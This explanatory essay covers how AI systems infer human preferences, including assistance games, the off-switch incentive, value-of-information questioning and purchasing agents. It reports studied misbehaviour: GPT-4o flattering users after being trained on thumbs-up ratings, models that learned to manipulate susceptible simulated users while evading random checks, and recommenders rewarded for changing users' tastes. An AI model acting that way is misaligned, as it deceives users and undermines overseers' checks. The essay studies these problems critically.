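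Their alternative describes a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each concept separately, then tries to combine these evaluations, which may leave some options unranked, and then decides what to do. In the second stage, the person could also treat some values as limits while pursuing others. This might describe the neighbour's refusal to sell her view better than saying she gives landscape an enormous weight.

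John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has made the related point that people value things as they conceive them. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf because he thinks it contains tuna. He wants the tuna he pictures in the can, but there is none. This mistake is easy to correct, but correction is harder when a person's concept doesn't match anything in a more accurate picture of the world. If the man at the gym trains to "sweat out toxins", a machine that knows physiology well won't find the thing he wants more of. It has to work out what he would want if he knew better, which it can't learn from his visits to the gym.

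### The case for a richer reward function

Supporters of reward functions can accept most of these examples and still reject the conclusion. If a function based on the present moment can't represent a promise, they can add the person's past promises to the description of the situation. If the man trains because he told his sister he would run a race with her, the function can reward him for keeping his word. It can also have separate features for health, looks and company, and depend on his beliefs or his whole history. On this view, a machine gets his value wrong because it had too little data or too short a list of explanations, not because it used a reward function.

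Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that utility functions over whole histories can represent things like promises. But they point out that a person's behaviour, which already fits many simpler reward functions, fits even more of these. The same flexibility allows functions that reward only the exact sequence of acts the person performed. Some utility functions would also take so long to calculate that no human could be using them.

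Supporters therefore have to show that data people could realistically collect would single out a suitable reward function. Showing that one exists is not enough, since one nearly always does. A fair test would be to train a program on the man's evenings before the gym closed and see whether it predicts what he does afterwards. This will probably be difficult, because some of the weights for the simulated drivers came out wrong even though the correct explanation was on the program's list and the data had no errors.

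Critics have to show that a reward function still misses something when it includes beliefs, history and a separate weight for each value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using language models to supply the meanings of concepts such as helpfulness, but they don't test whether their three stages predict people better than a rich reward function would. Their strongest case is probably that people leave some options unranked. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and more data would not reveal a ranking that doesn't exist.

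The disagreement makes little practical difference for the man at the gym, because a function with separate weights for health, looks and company already contains his reason for going. It could matter a great deal for the woman deciding whether to emigrate. A machine that ranks every pair of options might score leaving 0.01 higher than staying and book her a flight on that basis, whereas one that can leave the two options unranked has a reason to let her decide.

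## Asking people and combining answers with behaviour

The woman deciding whether to emigrate could tell a machine what worries her, so it would have to guess much less, and the machine could save her some effort by asking the right questions. Plain inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow either, because it models a person who acts as usual while the machine only watches.

### A game with one shared score

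*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the inference as a game played by a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The game starts with a random draw of the person's reward function, which depends on a number or list of numbers, θ. Only she sees θ, but both know how likely each value was. They then act in the same environment, each seeing what the other does, and both receive the reward that θ assigns to the result. If the robot infers that she wants coffee, it therefore earns reward by getting her some, not by having coffee itself.

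Her score also includes the results of everything the robot does later, so she can raise it by teaching the robot. In one example, a woman needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) gives the totals for her two best options when θ is 0.49, which means she slightly prefers staples.

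| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and would make 90 staples. By making one of each, she gives up 2 cents and gets $4.10 more from the robot.

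Making two staples leaves her with 92 staples, worth $92(1 − θ), while making one of each leaves her with items worth $51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it would expect her to do this only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Teaching adds less here than it might seem from the table. Averaged over every possible θ, the total is $51.50 if the robot learns nothing, $69.00 if it watches her make what she likes best, and $69.27 if she teaches. Nearly all of the gain comes from watching, and teaching helps only in the 11% of cases in which she is close to indifferent, though it helps a lot in some of those.

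Teaching can matter more when there is more to convey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated people steering a robot round a grid with several rewarding areas. Someone who simply tried to collect the most reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned nothing about the others. Someone who was teaching visited the second-best area too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robots that had teachers did better afterwards. To teach well, though, the teacher needs to know what the robot already believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes that both players know the robot's starting probabilities, but few owners of a real robot would know them.

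The game can also include asking permission. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and its owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is 6. Russell's slides include the general result that a robot in this position has a positive incentive to let her switch it off. The size of the incentive depends on her judgement. If she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as going ahead.

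The shared score is harder to arrange for several people. If a robot adds up the payoffs of two colleagues, one who mildly prefers staples can gain by acting as though he strongly prefers them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such games. They study a version in which people first choose things for themselves, so a colleague who exaggerates ends up with staples he didn't need. This reduces the incentive to mislead the robot.

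### From stationery to houses

Earlier experiments with assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

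A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a search program uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's block changes from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%.

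The simulated builder was difficult to get right. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players poorly and finished houses far too quickly. Copying real players gave good predictions, but those models built too slowly because small errors piled up. The best models combined copying with planning. They solved the planner problem described earlier well enough for one game, using recordings of five people.

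Real players then built the same house alone and with different helpers. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, when a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the row. But the players were following a blueprint on the screen, so they knew exactly what they wanted and never changed their minds.

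Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the moves and a second language model to judge whether the chatbot completed the user's task. Such a chatbot would have an incentive to ask questions. It is less clear whether it would keep track of its uncertainty about what the user wants, because training rewards what a model does in the practice conversations, and a model could learn to ask good questions only there.

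### Choosing a question

A machine that can ask still has to pick a question. A common method is to choose the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, which it can calculate as

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H is entropy, measured here in bits. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the machine had her reward function. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer, but the machine can't predict her answer.

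Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to its owner wanting it to keep hot coffee away from people. It could ask her to choose between two routes, one close to a guest and one further away. If she would pick the distant route 95% of the time if she has this preference and 5% of the time if she doesn't, both answers are equally likely based on the robot's information, so the uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit. Her own inconsistency accounts for 0.29 bits of that, so the question provides 0.71 bits of information about her preference. If the routes were so similar that she would choose at random whatever her preference, the question would provide no information. A choice between two options can provide at most 1 bit, so identifying one of a thousand equally likely reward functions takes at least ten such questions.

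The calculation goes wrong if the machine's starting beliefs are wrong. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping it away from her laptop and forgets about the people nearby. A robot that assumes the demonstration reflects everything she cares about becomes confident that she doesn't mind how close it gets to them, and uses its first few questions to correct that belief.

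Their method sorts features into three groups before the robot asks any questions. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations covered consistently, such as the laptop, and discards what it learned about features she neglected. It assumes a weight near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as an apple on the table. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when the robot picks questions with the information gain formula, it asks about those. It can also tell her which feature it is unsure of.

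In simulations, this improved the robot's performance over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each helped, and helped more together. Participants also found the questions easier with explanations. However, the conditions were favourable, because the researchers told participants what to want and gave the program the feature that the demonstrations had neglected.

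Directing someone's attention to one feature can also hide how they weigh it against others. In some of the simulations, robots that gave explanations did well at first and then got worse, because a person who considers only the distance to the guest reveals nothing about how to balance it against the laptop. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had mentioned.

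Merker and colleagues' reward function had one weight for each of a few features. To estimate information gain, a program samples many reward functions that fit the answers so far, which is slow when the reward function is a large neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) speeds this up by tracking uncertainty along a small number of directions in which the network can vary.

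### Questions that would change what the machine does

The most informative question may not be the most useful one. Suppose an assistant is ordering dinner for a woman. It thinks she is equally likely to prefer rice or noodles, and that there is a 5% chance she is allergic to peanuts. Asking about rice would give it 1 bit of information, and asking about peanuts only 0.29. But her preferred choice of rice or noodles is worth only 1 more to her than the other, so asking gains 0.5 on average over guessing. Peanut sauce is worth 2 if she isn't allergic and −100 if she is. Without asking, the assistant should leave it out. If it asks, it can add the sauce 95% of the time, for an average gain of 1.9. If the time and irritation of answering a question are as bad for her as losing 0.6, the assistant should ask about peanuts and guess about rice.

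*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this reasoning into assistants based on language models. The assistant lists several things the user might mean, simulates how each kind of user would answer a question, and estimates how much better it could do with the answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a simulated kitchen, users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of these, compared with 44% for a program that the test's developers had trained to ask questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about half, roughly as many as a program that asked at every step, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

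The program also asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, relying on their corrections instead. This works better for a question about a film's release date than for one about a peanut allergy, where a wrong answer could cause harm before the user corrects it.

Language models don't seem to be good at asking for clarification by themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models to ask for clarification whenever they were unsure what a description referred to. The models often didn't, even in very simple games.

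Training can help models ask better questions, and it helps with real people too. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid some details from detailed descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78% of the hidden details and the untrained one 28%. Without questions, both did about equally badly, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

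They then asked 76 people to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph, while one of the two assistants asked them questions until they chose to stop. People answered 2.81 questions per picture with the trained assistant, compared with 4.90 with the other, and got somewhat closer matches in less time, though each question and answer was longer. As in the Minecraft study, participants already had the right answer in front of them. But someone who wants a picture for her kitchen may not know whether it should include a boat until an assistant asks, and the question itself may lead her to include one.

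### What people say and what they do

People's answers contain errors too. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. Across 28 studies, the typical stated amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in some studies it was many times the real one. People also overestimate what they will do. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. A change of 0.66 standard deviations in intentions led to a change of only 0.36 standard deviations in behaviour.

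Other values don't show up in behaviour at all. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked American households what they would pay to prevent another spill like it. The median answer was about $31. Most of those households would never visit that coast or buy anything connected with it, so their purchases could not have shown that they cared. The students who would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok also could not show this through their own choices.

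It is less clear that the $31 measures anything precisely. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They may have been expressing concern about birds in general rather than valuing a particular number of them. Their answers are good evidence that they cared, but don't reliably show how much.

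An observer can combine what people say with what they do, weighting each by its likelihood ratio. Suppose a man says he would happily pay more for free-range eggs, then buys the cheapest box. If 90% of people who care about hens would say this, and so would 60% of people who don't, his words multiply the odds that he cares by 1.5. If 50% of those who care buy the cheapest eggs anyway, compared with 90% of those who don't, his purchase multiplies the odds by 0.56. Together, his words and his purchase multiply the odds by 0.83, which is slight evidence that he doesn't care.

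If he has only $10 until Friday, he would probably buy the cheapest eggs whatever he thinks of hens. With figures of 90% and 98%, the purchase multiplies the odds by only 0.92, and the combined evidence is now slightly in his favour, at 1.38. One question about his budget has reversed the conclusion without changing anything he said or did about eggs. (These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that what he says and what he buys are independent once we know whether he cares and what he can afford.)

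### Using one trusted signal to interpret the rest

A company with millions of users can't interview each of them about every click, but it may have one signal it trusts. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used Twitter's "See less often" button as such a signal. They assumed that nobody presses it on something they value, and used that assumption to work out what the other behaviours meant.

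The simplest version needs only one division:

P(not valued | behaviour) = P(button | behaviour) ÷ P(button | not valued)

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 1% of the notifications they click, then half of the notifications they click are ones they don't value. If they press it on 0.1% of those they retweet, that share is only 5%. People rarely press the button, but millions of users produce enough presses to estimate these rates.

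This version gave poor results on Twitter because opening a notification makes people more likely to press the button. They often have to open it to find out that they don't want it. If they press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they open, and on 1% of all the notifications they open, then a quarter of the opened notifications are unwanted, not half. Milli and colleagues' first models left out this effect and treated most clicks as signs that the notification was unwanted. Adding the effect changed the estimates a great deal.

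| What the user did | Estimated chance of value, ignoring the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The model can also account for combinations of behaviours. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) if the user had opened the notification from her phone's home screen, and weaker evidence (0.64) if she was already in the app and could have stayed for many reasons.

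These figures are better for ranking behaviours than as probabilities, because Milli and colleagues obtained them by assuming that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. What "value" means also depends on which signal is trusted. The model puts a reply at 0.93, although people on X seem to reply almost regardless of whether a post matches their values. Somebody enjoying a furious argument has no reason to press "See less often", so the method counts the argument as something she values. Data from the button can't show whether it should. Milli and colleagues suggest checking such a measure against surveys, much as researchers asked people directly about the posts in their feeds in the later audit of Twitter.

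They decided against using likes as the trusted signal because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely.

### Approval is behaviour too

Users' ratings of a chatbot's answers can favour agreeable ones, even though a thumbs-up seems less ambiguous than a like because the only thing to approve of is the answer. OpenAI acknowledged this bias in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It had released the update after trials with users looked good, even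 though some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off.

The ratings were presumably sincere. A man who shows a chatbot his plan to open a restaurant, and hears that it is brilliant, presses thumbs-up because he is pleased. He does so right away, but it takes him about a year to find out whether the plan works. His approval is good evidence of how the answer made him feel and much weaker evidence that it helped him. Asking him again a year later would give better evidence, but a company that updates its models every few weeks may not want to wait that long.

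Training a language model on users' approval can teach it to manipulate susceptible users, not just to flatter everyone a little. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. A random check of a few conversations would probably have missed the problem.

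Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove this incentive because the machine's score depends on what the person wants, not on whether she presses a button. This is true within the game, where θ exists and the rules use it, but in practice somebody has to supply the score. In their outline for chatbots, a language model does this after reading a description of the user's task. In their version for programmers, hidden tests do. It is hard to score well on hidden tests without doing the task, but it may be easier to get a good score from a language model that way, and a restaurant plan has no hidden tests and can be checked only by going to the restaurant.

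### When the machine changes what people want

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's preferences, θ, never change. Real preferences do, and Russell's slides list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the features of people that the theory has yet to handle. The difficulty is greatest when the machine causes the change. Suppose a video app predicts that a woman likes soap operas and shows her little else for a month, and she comes to like them. Its records support the prediction, but they would look much the same if she had liked soap operas all along.

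Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for this kind of influence. In an invented example, the woman gets 5 points of enjoyment from an evening of documentaries and 3 from an evening of soap operas. After 30 evenings of soap operas, she would get 8 from each further one. Suppose the app adds up her enjoyment, scoring each evening by her tastes at the time. Compared with showing documentaries, changing her tastes loses 60 points over the first 30 evenings and gains 3 an evening after that, so it gives a higher total if the app plans more than 50 evenings ahead.

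Whether the app should do it depends on which of her preferences count.

| Standard for judging the app | What the app should do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Her enjoyment at the time, added up | Change her tastes, if it plans far enough ahead | Rewards manipulation |
| Her enjoyment tonight | Show documentaries | Rules out anything that takes time to appreciate |
| Her original preferences | Show documentaries | She could never outgrow them |
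| The preferences she would have developed without the app | Depends on what those are | Nobody can observe them |
| Only changes that both her old and new preferences favour | Leave her tastes alone | Forbids many good changes as well |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including versions of these. They find that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful, and they doubt that there is a simple solution. For instance, planning less far ahead reduces the incentive to manipulate, but it would also stop a language tutor from setting exercises that a pupil will be glad of next year.

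Asking her doesn't fully solve the problem, since after the month of soap operas she may sincerely say that she prefers them. It helps to ask before as well as after, and to ask about the change itself. A woman who took up opera because a friend kept inviting her can usually say how it happened and be glad that it did. She might feel differently if she learned that an app had steered her towards soap operas because they were cheap to license. A company can also leave a randomly chosen group of users out of a new recommendation system. If their tastes don't change in the same direction as other users' tastes, the system is probably causing the change.

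### Agents that can spend money

Personal agents released in autumn 2026 can buy things for their users, so a wrong guess about a preference may lead to an unwanted purchase. Operator, an earlier agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, was supposed to ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email.

That rule depends only on the kind of action, so it is easy to understand and check. It doesn't require the agent to estimate how unsure it is about what its user wants, which the experiments with language models suggest it would often do poorly. But the rule treats a weekly milk order the same as a new sofa. A user who has approved 50 milk orders without reading them may approve the wrong sofa without reading that order either, and her approval is then about as informative as the automatic payments for a magazine. An agent that weighed the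 value of an answer against the burden of asking would order the milk without asking but check with her about the sofa. A cautious agent could combine the two rules and ask about every purchase above a limit the user has set, and about cheaper ones when the answer is likely to matter.

The agent also has to avoid mistaking its own choices for its user's preferences. If it picks a brand of coffee because the shop listed it first, and she drinks it without complaint, her purchase history will eventually show six months of the same coffee. Unless the agent keeps her choices separate from its own, it will grow more confident about a preference she never had.
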